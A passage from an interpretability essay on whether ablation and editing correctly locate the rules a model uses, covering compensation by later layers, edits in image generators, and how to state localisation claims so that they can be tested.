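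Suppose layer 18 adds 4 points to an answer, layer 20 adds 1 and a later feedforward layer subtracts 2, for a total of 3. After layer 18 is ablated, layer 20 adds 3 and the feedforward layer subtracts only 0.5, so the total is 2.5. In this invented example, removing a layer that contributes 4 points lowers the total by only 0.5. A researcher who ranks layers by ablation would pass over layer 18. Another who chooses it for its large direct effect and edits it to weaken the answer might see little change and wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

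This compensation differs from redundancy, in which two layers always carry the same signal, because layer 20 contributes more only after the ablation. To detect it, a researcher has to measure the later layers again after the intervention, then ablate the located layer and the compensating layer together. In a diffusion model, the check would also have to cover later denoising steps, because they receive the altered picture and might repair it.

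It's uncertain how much the other layers in an image generator compensate when one layer is edited. Butt and colleagues saw no compensation when they removed layer 18's contribution in FLUX.1, but other layers might restore a rule about reflections more easily.

### A correct location for a different purpose

The located layers may still be correctly identified as taking part in the existing computation. But changing that computation requires a place where new weights will produce the intended result without too much damage, and that place may have had no role before. For example, edits to random attention heads made a language model more truthful, although those heads had shown no sign of being involved.

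Whether NeMo's neurons are the right place to edit depends on how the model is released, even though their role in responding to the original captions stays the same. A company that runs a model on its own servers and accepts only written prompts can get real protection from switching them off, and Kowalczuk and colleagues describe pruning as a useful first layer of protection. For a company that publishes the weights, these neurons are the wrong target, because anyone can then search for other triggers.

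Weights that hold a rule can also serve too many purposes to be a good place to edit it. Wang and colleagues tried to change only one ear of a generated cat and failed, which might suggest that both ears depend on the same weights. If so, those weights hold the shape of an ear but are a poor place to edit just one.

But if this defence of localisation can explain every failed edit by a difference in aims, no failure could count against a location. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating in advance what the location implies. If they claim only that a layer passes the window's influence on to the table, then blocking that influence at the layer should weaken the shine, unless another route or a later layer compensates. A failed attempt to invert the rule there would be only weak evidence against their claim. If they claim that the layer's weights are the source of the rule, then transplanting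 those weights into a matching generator that lacks the rule should reproduce at least part of the shine, and a failure to do so would count against the claim.
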